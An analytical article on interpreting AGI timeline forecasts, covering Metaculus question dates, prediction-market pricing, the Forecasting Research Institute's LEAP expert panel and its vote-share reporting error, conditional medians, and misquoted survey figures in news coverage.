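Metaculus says its administrators may clarify an open question, which is usually most appropriate when the question hasn't been open long or when the change adds detail without altering the meaning. If a test or data source no longer exists, they try to replace it with an equivalent. Some edits are minor, such as one to the strong question, where the link to the Ferrari instructions now leads to an archived copy from January 2025 and so must have been changed then or later. Forecasters on both questions also have to predict future rulings. If people dispute whether a system meets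 the weak criteria, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. On the strong question, Metaculus administrators judge whether the Turing test was well designed.

### Why the weak date moved later while AI improved

In early 2020 the Metaculus community's forecast date for weakly general AI was around 2051. By about 2023 it had moved some 25 years earlier, to January 2026, as The Decoder reported. It has since moved later.

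| Date of reading | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 or earlier | 21 October 2027 | 31 July 2032 |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | – |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | – |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

Metaculus counted 1,523 forecasters on the weak question at the time of the first row and 1,663 by July 2025. The July 2026 dates come from its list of questions.

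Between August 2025 and July 2026, the weak date moved 16 months later, even though AI systems improved a great deal. A forecast can move later simply because time has passed and the event hasn't happened, so the shift doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters became less optimistic about AI.

On 31 August 2025 the community gave a 25% chance that the weak criteria would be met by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. A straight line between the first two points gives about 34% by 20 June 2026. Suppose a forecaster held this curve, learned nothing else, and accepted on 20 June 2026 that no system had met the criteria. She would have to discard the 34% and rescale the remaining 66% to 100%. Her new median would be the date when the old curve reached 67% (34% plus half of 66%), which is around the middle of 2029 on a straight line between the last two points.

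Metaculus's actual figure on 20 June 2026 was 23 June 2028. The real curve probably flattens between 2027 and 2030, which would make the calculated date some months earlier, but still after June 2028. The passage of time could therefore explain the whole shift. If anything, the crowd now expected a slightly earlier date than its previous forecast implied.

This calculation assumes that forecasters have ruled out every system announced so far, but they don't have to. The question resolves to the date when a qualifying system was first publicly described, even if the decision that it qualifies comes much later. A forecaster who suspects that an existing system qualifies can leave some probability on past dates, and her forecast date will then move less.

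The strong question provides a useful check. Between October 2025 and July 2026, its date moved eight months earlier, from June 2033 to October 2032, while the weak question's date moved ten months later. By the same reasoning as before, nine uneventful months should have moved the strong date about a year later. A general loss of confidence in AI should have moved both dates later. This evidence is only suggestive, because the strong question's forecasts are very spread out. In October 2025, the middle half of its probability ran from October 2028 to June 2045, so an eight-month shift is small by comparison.

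The remaining possibility is that the weak criteria themselves are making the forecast date later. The mathematics item can't be too difficult, since it requires only a 75th-percentile SAT score and AI reached a gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Atari item is a more likely obstacle, because developers have little commercial reason to show that their latest general-purpose model can learn Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours. They also have little commercial reason to run a Turing test in the style of a defunct contest.

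However, the question can also resolve without anyone running the tests, if a system's developers make a "confident credible statement" that it could meet the criteria. The explanation therefore holds only if developers are unwilling both to run the tests and to make such a statement, which is plausible but remains conjecture. Separate forecasts for each criterion, and for the chance that anyone will test a system or announce that it qualifies, would help to show whether forecasters expect the delay to come from AI capabilities or from testing and announcements.

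A change in the active crowd could also have contributed. The weak question had 1,674 forecasters at the end of August 2025 and about 1,700 the following June, so it gained at most 75, allowing for rounding. If the 75 most recent forecasts had all come from newcomers, those newcomers would have held about 60% of the weight. Existing members who updated after them would have reduced this share, but the forecaster count doesn't show how many did.

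The factors that users list beside the questions don't help much in choosing between these explanations. On 30 October 2025, the weak question's list included an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna, a factor with 22 votes. In March 2026, the strong question's list included AI companies losing their funding as a reason for AGI to come *earlier*.

Forecasts on related questions don't always fit together either. On the same day in October 2025, forecasters expected the first superintelligent AI 32.8 months after weak AGI. Adding that to the weak date gives July 2030, almost three years before the date for the strong question, even though a superintelligent system should be able to assemble a model car, as the strong question requires. Medians can't strictly be added, and only 332 people had answered the superintelligence question, against about 1,800 for the strong question.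 Anyone who builds a timeline from several Metaculus dates is therefore combining the views of different crowds.

Sarma and colleagues give a single figure for the two AGI questions, a fall from 50 years to five. But in October 2025 the forecast date for the weak question was two years away and the date for the strong question was nearly eight, so a reader needs to know which question a "Metaculus date" refers to.

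### From a price to a probability

Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* stresses that Metaculus is not a prediction market. *Metaculus and medians* relays the complaint that people on Metaculus, unlike traders in a market, can't choose how much to bet, so someone who knows a subject well counts no more than someone who is guessing.

A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens by a deadline and nothing if it doesn't. At a price of 40 cents, someone who believes the chance is 50% expects to gain 10 cents on each contract, so she buys and pushes the price up. Someone who believes the chance is 30% bets against it and pushes the price down. If people can trade freely and cheaply, the price settles between their views, and observers read 40 cents as a 40% chance.

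This works less well when the deadline is years away, because traders could have earned interest on the money. Suppose they can get 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar in four years is then worth about 85 cents today, so a trader who thinks an event has a 40% chance will pay no more than 34 cents for a contract with four years to run. If the price is 40 cents, betting against the event costs 60 cents, but a 60% chance of a dollar in four years is worth only 51 cents today. She therefore has no reason to trade unless the price falls below 34 cents or rises above 49.

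| Trader's belief | Prices she leaves alone, one year to run | Four years to run |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 to 9 cents | 4 to 19 cents |
| 40% | 38 to 42 cents | 34 to 49 cents |

The problem is worst for unlikely events. A four-year contract could stay at 18 cents even if every trader believed the chance was 5%, because betting against the event would tie up 82 cents and be expected to earn less than a savings account pays. Fees widen these ranges. A charge of two cents per contract would stretch the range in the example from 34–49 cents to 32–51 cents. Paying interest on money held in open contracts narrows the ranges.

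Some contracts also attract very few traders. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* is a play-money market that copies the criteria of Metaculus's strong question. Its expected date was 2036.04 in April 2025 and 2036.38 a year later, apparently with 23 traders throughout. A price that hardly moves could mean that nothing has changed the traders' minds, but with so few of them it could equally mean that nobody has been checking the market.

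Manifold's figure is also a different statistic. An expected date is a mean, so a small chance of a very late arrival makes it later. If 2029, 2032 and 2050 were equally likely, the median would be 2032 and the mean 2037. The gap between Manifold's 2036 and Metaculus' 2032 could therefore arise even if both groups held the same view.

### A contract on one company

TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) quotes a January 2026 price of 40% on the market Kalshi for OpenAI achieving AGI by 2030. It also reports that Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033, dates that match the strong question. A straight line between these two points gives about 31% by 2030.

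If both figures referred to the same kind of AGI, OpenAI's couldn't be the higher one, because AGI from OpenAI would also count as AGI from any developer. Tied-up money could explain the gap if traders thought OpenAI's chance was the full 31%, since they wouldn't bet against a four-year contract at 41 cents or less. But OpenAI has several strong competitors, and if traders thought its chance was 20%, they should have bet against the contract at any price above 32 cents.

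The more likely explanation is that the contract covers an easier event. A market's operators have to be able to check the outcome, and a company's announcement is much easier to check than a robot assembling a Ferrari. A company might announce AGI under its own definition years before any system passes the tests on Metaculus. It might also have legal or commercial reasons never to announce it, in which case the price could be too low as a forecast of the technology.

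On 30 October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that a major AI laboratory would claim during 2025 to have developed AGI. On a separate question two months earlier, they had given a 25% chance that a weakly general system would be public by 9 January 2026, nine days after the first question's deadline. The two figures are compatible, because a system could meet the weak criteria without its developer calling it AGI. But a reader who took either figure as "the chance of AGI by the end of 2025" could have been wrong by a factor of 25.

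TechBullion also quotes 9% for AGI by 2027 on another market, Polymarket. If the contract had a year to run, that is roughly the highest price that traders who believed the chance was 5% would not have bet against.

### Averaging the platforms

Some websites gather these sources into a dashboard and publish one average date for AGI. For example, a hypothetical dashboard could combine three real readings, two from July 2026 for the weak question (August 2028) and the strong question (October 2032), and one from April for Manifold's market (2036.4). Their plain average would be 2032.6, or about August 2032.

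That date averages two medians and a mean, and it doesn't correspond to any event. The strong criteria count twice, because Manifold's market copies them, while the weak criteria count once. Leaving Manifold out would move the average to September 2030 without any change in AI or in anyone's beliefs. Adding a contract such as Kalshi's would require a further assumption, because a 40% chance by 2030 is one point on a curve and doesn't give a middle date.

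Averaging whole probability curves would at least avoid mixing means with medians, but the result would still be a blend of two events.

A dashboard can still help readers follow the direction of opinion, as long as its sources stay the same. They will change when the weak question resolves. Suppose a company announced next month that its system met the weak criteria, and the dashboard dropped the question because it was settled. If the other two readings did not change, the average would jump from 2032.6 to 2034.6, putting AGI two years later even though AI had just passed one of its milestones.

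## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: a vote share, a conditional date and the same people asked twice

Forecasters join and leave Metaculus questions as they like, so it's hard to tell whether a date moved because people changed their minds. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids this problem by surveying the same invited people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament, started the panel in June 2025 and plans monthly surveys for at least three years. The panel's figures are still easy to misread. For one of them, the institute asked panelists to forecast a vote but published the result as a probability. The panel's date for AGI is also conditional.

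### Who is on the panel

By the end of the third survey, 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public had completed at least one survey. AI Impacts finds its respondents through six publication venues, whereas LEAP looks for experts whom policymakers are likely to consult, such as highly cited computer scientists, economists who study technology, staff of AI companies and researchers at think tanks. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of candidates listed in each field and the number who took part.

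| Field | Candidates | Took part | Share | Experts by current job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8% | 76 |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 9% | 68 |
| AI industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3% | 76 |
| AI policy | 881 | 96 | 11% | 119 |
| Total | 4,013 | 280 | 7% | 339 |

The last column has a higher total, presumably because it includes people whom other invitees had recommended. Industry staff were the least likely to join, and only 20 of the 76 industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. LEAP therefore includes some people who no longer publish and whom AI Impacts misses, but not many.

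To limit non-response bias, Murphy and colleagues weight the answers so that the panel resembles the people invited in age, gender, education, employer and several other characteristics. In the first survey, 8% of respondents worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited. Weighting raised that share to 16% and lowered the share with ties to effective altruism from 28% to 12%, close to the 14% among those invited. Neither change affected the results much, though weighting can't correct for differences of opinion between laboratory staff who joined and those who declined.

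Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, plus prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and the median superforecaster spent 90, compared with about 16 minutes for AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

For many quantities, panelists state the values that they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. The median expert, for example, expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030. The same answers produce three different ranges around that figure:

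| What the range covers | Range |
|---|---|
| The middle half of all experts' probability curves combined | 7.3% to 34.6% |
| The middle half of the experts' own 50% values | 9% to 30% |
| The median of the experts' 25% values and of their 75% values | 9% to 28% |

Only the first range includes both the experts' disagreement with one another and each expert's own uncertainty. The two parts add up when the analyst measures them as variances, which are squared standard deviations:

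total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's mean forecasts

Across the panel's questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variance to individual experts' uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between experts. If the experts all agreed on the mean forecast but stayed as unsure as before, the standard deviation would fall by only about 30%.

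### A vote share reported as a probability

In the first survey, panelists read descriptions of three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks and outperforms every human programmer. A moderate scenario lies between them. Panelists estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists, when asked at the end of 2030, would choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress.

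On average, the experts gave 28% to the slow scenario and 23% to the rapid one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. In their November 2025 report, Murphy and colleagues described the 23% as the chance the average expert gave to the world most closely matching the rapid scenario.

But the survey had asked for a share of votes. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote might put the candidate's chance of winning at 90%, and nobody could work out that chance from the vote share alone.

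Yarrow Bouchard, a reader, noticed the mistake. The pseudonymous forum writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, then set out its consequences with an example. An expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 49 of 57 panelists to vote "rapid" if progress has been rapid, and 13 to do so if it hasn't. The institute scores these answers by squared error, so her best answer is the average of the two results, weighted by how likely she thinks each is:

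0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 ≈ 21 panelists, or 37%

(The original post gives the total as 20 because of a small arithmetic error.) The report would have listed this expert's probability of rapid progress as 37%, when she gave it 23%. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. If the institute had scored by absolute error, her best answer would have been 13 panelists, because she thinks that result more likely than not.

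The calculation can also be run backwards. Let r be an expert's probability of rapid progress, a the share of panelists she expects to vote "rapid" if it happens, and b the share if it doesn't. Then

answer = r·a + (1 − r)·b

r = (answer − b) / (a − b)

The table applies this to an expert who answered 23%.

| Votes for "rapid" if progress is rapid | Votes for "rapid" if it isn't | Her probability of rapid progress |
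|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 86% | 22.8% | under 1% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The report's wording was right only for an expert who expected the panel to be unanimous and correct. The third row uses the votes from the example above, 49 and 13 out of 57. An expert who expected those votes and answered 23% would have thought rapid progress almost impossible.

These conversions also assume that people answered the survey question as written. titotal doubts that they did, since the question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages and nothing at the end reminded respondents what they were estimating. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said he had misread it. The report also described the question inconsistently. A footnote described it as a question about the probability that panelists would choose each scenario, which matches neither the survey question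 nor the main text. Some respondents probably gave their own probability of rapid progress, in which case the reported 23% averages answers to different questions and no formula can recover what the experts believed.

This also makes it harder to compare groups. The public's average answer for the rapid scenario was 26%, higher than the experts' 23%, although the public expected slower progress than experts on most other questions. The public might really have thought rapid progress more likely, or they might have misread the question more often than experts did, or expected the experts on the panel to be easily impressed.

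### What "best matching" leaves out

Even a correctly worded probability would not have been the chance that the rapid scenario comes true, because panelists in 2030 will have to choose the closest of three descriptions. A vote for "rapid" could mean that AI has fallen short of the rapid scenario but is closer to it than to the moderate one. Similarly, a world in which AI had barely improved since 2025 would count as slow.

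Bouchard objected that the slow scenario already assumes a lot of progress. It includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, whereas Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. Bouchard thought that calling this "slow" might lead respondents to expect more progress than if the survey had asked about it directly. One of the report's authors replied that other people had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. He also noted that panelists only had to judge which description fitted best overall, even if they didn't expect every item in it.

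The two complaints suggest that respondents disagreed about what AI could do in 2025 as well as about what would happen next. Two panelists could expect identical systems in 2030 and still vote differently, because one would call them a small improvement and the other a large one. Asking each person how close current systems were to each scenario would have helped separate these disagreements, but it would have lengthened an already long question. The institute had tested versions with a section on current capabilities and dropped that section, partly because longer surveys reduce the quality of answers.

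### Why ask what other people will say?

According to titotal, the institute asked experts to forecast a vote share, rather than give their own probability of rapid progress, because it wanted to score the answers. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario happened, but anyone will be able to count the panelists' votes. Intersubjective resolution means settling a question this way, by what a group of people will say instead of by an outside measurement.

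Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, gave another reason for asking panelists to predict their colleagues' answers. A panelist may be so stubborn that he will call progress rapid whatever happens. His own opinion is then of little use, but he may still be good at predicting what his colleagues will say, and the institute can reward him for accuracy.

titotal accepted that scoring was a good reason to include some questions of this kind, but argued that one question can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. An answer of 50% could come from someone who gives rapid progress a 50% chance and trusts the panel to recognise it. It could equally come from someone who is sure progress will be slow but thinks that half the panelists will say "rapid" regardless.

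The institute's 2022 tournament used a related method, reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. If the others are trying to be accurate and have similar information, a person's own best estimate is usually a good guess at theirs. But someone who thinks an extinction risk is 10% and expects the comparison group's median to be 1% will do best by predicting 1%. LEAP's question has an advantage because the panelists who vote in 2030 will have seen what happened, so their vote should follow events more closely than another group's forecast from 2025 would.

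Another method, the "surprisingly popular" rule, is meant to find the correct answer when only a minority gives it. Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The analyst then picks the answer that more people gave than the group predicted.

For example, an organiser asks 100 people whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia. Sixty say Sydney and expect 20% of the group to say Canberra. The other 40 say Canberra, but many of them know that Sydney is a common mistake, so on average they expect only 30% to agree with them. The average prediction for Canberra is

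0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 30% = 24%

Canberra's actual share is 40%, which makes it surprisingly popular, so the rule picks it even though most people said Sydney. The rule works here because the people who know the answer also know why others get it wrong. Nobody knows about AI in 2030 in that way, although some panelists may understand both the evidence and their colleagues' mistakes better than others.

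The rule needs people's own answers as well as their predictions about the group. LEAP's scenario question collected only the predictions, so the institute couldn't have applied the rule.

### The correction, and a better set of questions

After discussing the criticism, the institute changed its report to say that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists" will choose the rapid scenario. It had corrected its public announcement by 25 November 2025, about two weeks after the report came out.

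Karger disagreed that the mistake was important, because the report had five main findings and each rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that the mistake didn't invalidate the report as a whole. But only a handful of the survey's 18 questions concerned AI progress in general, and the institute had quoted this one twice in its announcement.

Many of the panel's other forecasts support the finding that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies, so that finding doesn't depend on the 23%. But this question, even in its corrected form, doesn't give a single number for the chance of rapid progress by 2030.

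titotal suggests asking each expert for her own probability of rapid progress, the probability that "rapid" will get the most votes, and the share of votes it would get if progress really were rapid. The institute could score the second answer when the panel votes, and the third if progress turned out to be rapid. The first can't be scored, but it is what most readers want to know. The differences between the first two answers would also show how far the experts trust the panel.

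### The same scenarios put to more economists

A separate survey, whose experts were mostly economists, used the same three scenarios between October 2025 and February 2026. Its organisers asked for probabilities. One of the questions, for example, concerned the probability that a given scenario would be the one a panel of experts chose most often. LEAP included a shorter version of this survey in its own wave of 9 February to 2 March 2026, so the two sets of answers can be put side by side. These are the median probabilities for the rapid scenario, with the number of respondents in brackets:

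| Group | Economists' survey | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% (69) | 20% (54) |
| AI industry and policy experts | 15% (52) | 23% (126) |
| All experts | 10% (121) | 20% (231) |
| Superforecasters | 10% (38) | 15% (55) |
| General public | 19% (401) | 20% (706) |

LEAP's experts gave rapid progress twice the probability that experts in the first survey did. The difference in the share of economists, 57% in the first survey and 23% in LEAP, doesn't explain this, because LEAP's economists also gave it twice the probability that economists in the first survey did. Either the two surveys attracted different kinds of economists, or opinion had changed.

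Opinion might have changed between the surveys, since some people answered the first as early as October 2025, whereas all the LEAP answers came from February or early March. The public's answers were almost the same in both surveys, which counts a little against this explanation, although experts may follow AI news more closely. LEAP's members had also spent months answering questions about AI, so they may have become more familiar with recent progress. Because the two surveys asked different people, we can't tell from the answers which explanation is right.

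The two groups of economists disagreed mainly about how likely the rapid scenario was, and less about its effects. Asked to assume that scenario, the median economist expected annual US growth in 2030 of 3.3% in the first survey and 3.0% in LEAP.

The new LEAP figure of 20% is also not directly comparable with the first wave's 23%, because it is a median probability, whereas the 23% was a mean share of votes on a different question. In the economists' survey, the mean probability of rapid progress was 14%, four points above the median. A gap of that size in LEAP would be enough to produce the apparent fall from 23% to 20%. Murphy and colleagues chose the mean for the first wave because it keeps the total for the three scenarios at 100%. The medians for all LEAP experts in February 2026 add up to only about 94%.

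### What the 2050 date for AGI means

In LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute again asked panelists about the panel's future opinion. It asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. It then asked them to assume that this will happen and say when.

Here a panelist can answer with an ordinary probability, because either more than half of the panel will agree or it won't. The result is still a forecast of what the panel will say, and most panelists might take several years to accept that a system qualifies, or might accept one too soon. It is also unclear who would vote in 2050, since the institute has committed to only three years of surveys.

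An AGI system must outperform 90% of the human professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks. The comparison uses people's performance in 2025. The system must also be commercially available at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

A footnote in the same announcement defines AGI differently, as a commercial system that exceeds the *best* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That sets a higher standard for each task but doesn't require the system to cover every occupation. The longer definition is the one to quote with the date, because it appears in the institute's description of the question.

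The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The well-known date of 2050 is therefore a conditional median, which excludes the 20% chance that most panelists will not agree before 2100.

To include that chance, let p be the probability that it happens before 2100, and G(t) the probability that it happens by year t if it does happen before 2100. The probability without the condition is then

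F(t) = p × G(t)

| Year | If it happens before 2100 | Without that condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' answers therefore imply about a 40% chance by 2050. F(t) reaches 50% when G(t) reaches 50%/80%, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% and 75% points, so a straight line between 2050 and 2065 gives about 2057.

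The unconditional 50% date depends heavily on the 80%. If the experts had given the same conditional dates but only a 70% chance that it happens at all, that date would be about 2063. With a 50% chance, it would be the end of the century, and with any lower chance there would be no such date before 2100. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, which implies about a 40% chance by 2047.

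The conversion is only approximate because it multiplies medians from separate questions. The expert with the median probability need not be the expert with the median date. These three invented panelists show what can go wrong:

| | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Ben | 95% | 50% | 48% |
| Chloe | 30% | 90% | 27% |
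| Median | 80% | 50% | 27% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, as in the real results, but the median of the chances calculated for each panelist is 27%. With other answers, the true median could be higher than 40%. The institute could avoid this problem by multiplying each panelist's answers before taking the median. Without the individual answers, 40% by 2050 and an even chance by about 2057 are rough conversions, but they are better than treating 2050 as the date when experts think AGI becomes more likely than not.

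### The same people nine months later

The eighth wave also repeated a question from the first wave, which the panel answered in the summer of 2025. The question was how high AI's impact by 2040 will rank on the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("technology of the century"), agriculture at level 9 ("technology of the millennium") and the rise of humans at level 10.

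Each panelist divides 100% probability among the levels. A person's expected level is the sum of each level multiplied by its probability. Someone who gives level 7 a 40% chance, level 8 a 40% chance and level 9 a 20% chance has an expected level of 7.8.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the two waves using only matched respondents, of whom 264 were experts or superforecasters.

| Group | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
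|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A change of 0.20 is equivalent to moving 20 percentage points of probability up by one level, which is a moderate shift for nine months. Most participants (74%) stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice moved from level 7 to level 8.

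Matching respondents across waves matters because the panel loses members. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves alone. If those who left had expected a level half a point lower than those who stayed, their departure would have raised the average by about 0.12 points even if nobody had changed their mind. That is more than half of the change among the experts.

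Matching also reduces sampling error, because people who start high tend to stay high, and those lasting differences disappear when the analyst looks only at each person's change. If the changes follow a bell curve, the 26% who moved by more than one level imply a standard deviation of about 0.9. With 264 people, the margin of error on the average change is then

1.96 × 0.9/√264 ≈ 0.11

Two fresh samples would bring back all the differences between people. Suppose expected levels have a standard deviation of 1.2 across individuals, an invented but plausible figure. With 264 people in each sample, the margin of error on the difference would be

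1.96 × 1.2 × √(2/264) ≈ 0.20

A rise of 0.20 would then be hard to distinguish from chance, but in a matched group of this size it is nearly twice the margin of error. The margins are wider for experts and superforecasters taken separately, because each group is smaller, but comparing the same people's answers is still much stronger than comparing two fresh samples. The matched group is also far larger than the 49 people whose HLMI forecasts Zhang and colleagues could match between 2016 and 2019.

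Matching doesn't show why people changed their minds. Panelists can see the published results of earlier waves, so some may have changed their answers to be closer to the rest of the panel's, not because of new evidence about AI. The gap between experts and superforecasters shrank from 0.36 to 0.17, which fits either explanation. People who stay on a panel for nine months may also follow AI more closely than those who leave, so their views could have changed more than the original group's.

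### When the benchmark moved during fieldwork

The eighth wave asked about the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, near the end of the 22 days of fieldwork, METR's update showed that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had raised it to 3 hours and 6 minutes.

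The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. With more than seven months left, the record had already passed the public's forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts'.

An expert who answered "3.4 hours" on 21 April was predicting that the record would more than double, while one who gave the same answer on 10 May was predicting almost no further progress. The published median combines both kinds of answer, so if most people had replied before 8 May, it would mainly reflect what they believed before the news. Suppose that 80 of 100 panelists answered "3 hours" before the announcement, and the other 20 answered "5 hours" after it. The median would still be 3 hours, although everyone who knew about the new model had answered "5 hours".

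Comparing answers from before and after 8 May would show the effect of the news, but imperfectly, because people who reply in the last four days may differ from those who reply early. Asking the early respondents again would be better.

The news also affects the question about when AI will complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success. To reach eight hours, the record has to double about 2.4 times from 1.5 hours, but only about 1.4 times from 3 hours and 6 minutes. If a forecaster assumed a doubling every six months, then when the survey opened she would have expected the eight-hour mark in about 14 months, and once she had seen the new result, in about 8 months.

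The experts' median date for the eight-hour mark was 2030, which fits poorly with their forecast for the end of 2026. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December 2026 would mean doubling about every seven months. Reaching eight hours in 2030 would then mean doubling only about every two and a half to three years. Some experts may have expected progress to slow that sharply, while others may have answered the two questions without checking one against the other. The superforecasters' median date of 2028 requires a much smaller slowdown.

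## Published comparisons that set unlike figures side by side

The Forecasting Research Institute could measure a change of opinion on its LEAP panel because the same people had answered the same question twice. Journalists and reviewers have to work with whatever figures exist, and they often compare forecast dates from different questions, people and years.

### From 2060 to 2033 in six years

According to the headline of TechBullion's 2026 article on AGI predictions, the predicted date moved 27 years closer in six years, from 2060 to 2033. The opening paragraph describes both dates as the median expert estimate, but gives the starting date as a range, 2060 to 2070.

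The 2033 endpoint comes from Metaculus, as noted a few lines later in the article, and matches the strong question. According to the article, the Metaculus date in 2020 was roughly 50 years away, or about 2070, so a comparison using only Metaculus figures would start there.

TechBullion names no source for 2060, but it probably comes from surveys of AI researchers. AI Impacts' 2016 round gave 2061 for HLMI, and Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey gave 2060 for an easier milestone. TechBullion's *Where Are We on the AGI Timeline?* also starts from 2060, continues with AI Impacts' dates of 2059 and 2047, and ends with unnamed "surveys from 2025" at 2030 to 2035. The headline therefore seems to join a survey of researchers to a public forecasting platform. The changes within each source look different:

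| Source and event | Early date | Recent date | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, HLMI | 2061 (2016) | 2042 (December 2024) | 19 years earlier |
| AI Impacts, FAOL | 2136 (2016) | 2098 (December 2024) | 38 years earlier |
| Metaculus, strong question | about 2070 (2020) | about 2033 (early 2026) | about 37 years earlier |
| Metaculus, weak question | about 2051 (early 2020) | 2028 (July 2026) | about 23 years earlier |

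None of these forecasts moved by the headline's 27 years. The forecast on the strong question moved by 37 years, and researchers' HLMI forecasts moved by 19. AI Impacts ran no survey in 2020, so its surveys don't measure the change over exactly six years, but 18 of the 19 years of change came after the 2022 survey.

Adding a constant to one source's dates can't correct for the difference between the two definitions, because the gap between the dates changed direction. Around 2020, the date from Metaculus's strong question was about ten years later than the researchers' date. By December 2024 it was 2031, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. AI Impacts' respondents gave 2042 for HLMI in the same month, so the Metaculus date was now 11 years earlier than theirs. Either Metaculus forecasters changed their minds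 much more than the researchers did, or different people were forecasting there by 2024.

The four dates support only a claim about direction, since all of them moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues make this more modest claim in their RAND review, where they report the survey and Metaculus figures separately. They add that agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence. But the methods are only partly independent, because Metaculus forecasters can read the surveys, and both they and the survey respondents react to the same new AI systems.

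FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* avoids the problem by charting forecasters who have published at least two forecasts, so readers can compare each person's date with their earlier one.

### How 2047 became "2040 at the latest"

Several articles also give the wrong date for the 2023 survey. TechBullion and ZME Science both report a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, but the published date was 2047. Respondents who stated years did give 2040, but neither article mentions answer formats, so the match is probably a coincidence. The figure more likely came from *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?*, a widely quoted analysis by Cem Dilmegani of the research firm AIMultiple. In May 2025, the analysis summarised current surveys of researchers as predicting AGI "around 2040".

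Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026*, which reports on Dilmegani's analysis, describes the 2023 survey as suggesting AGI by "2040 at the latest", treating a middle date as the latest possible one. The survey's published HLMI curve reaches 20% in 2031 and 50% in 2047, which implies about 37% by 2040, so the combined forecast made HLMI more likely to arrive after 2040 than before.

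Live Science also reports a 50% probability of human-level AI "at some point between 2040 and 2061", based on ten surveys. In those surveys, the year by which human-level AI has a 50% chance of having arrived falls between 2040 and 2061, which doesn't mean the chance of arrival within that period is 50%. On the 2023 HLMI curve, that chance is only about 20%.

The November 2026 edition of Dilmegani's analysis in *AGI/Singularity* gives the correct figure of 2047 and puts most surveys' 50% dates between 2047 and 2061. But its headline answer is the late 2020s to early 2030s. That range fits the forecasting platforms and the entrepreneurs, even though more than 6,000 of the 10,000 predictions mentioned in the title come from the surveys.

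Dilmegani and TechBullion also describe a January 2026 update by eight forecasters from Samotsvety. This looks like the update that Samotsvety (2023) published after a meeting on 21 January 2023, for which eight members submitted forecasts. Dilmegani reports a 10% probability of AGI in 2026. If the forecast was made in January 2023, it gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2026, a period of about four years, but a reader who thinks it dates from January 2026 will take it as the chance for a single year.

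### A definition from another survey

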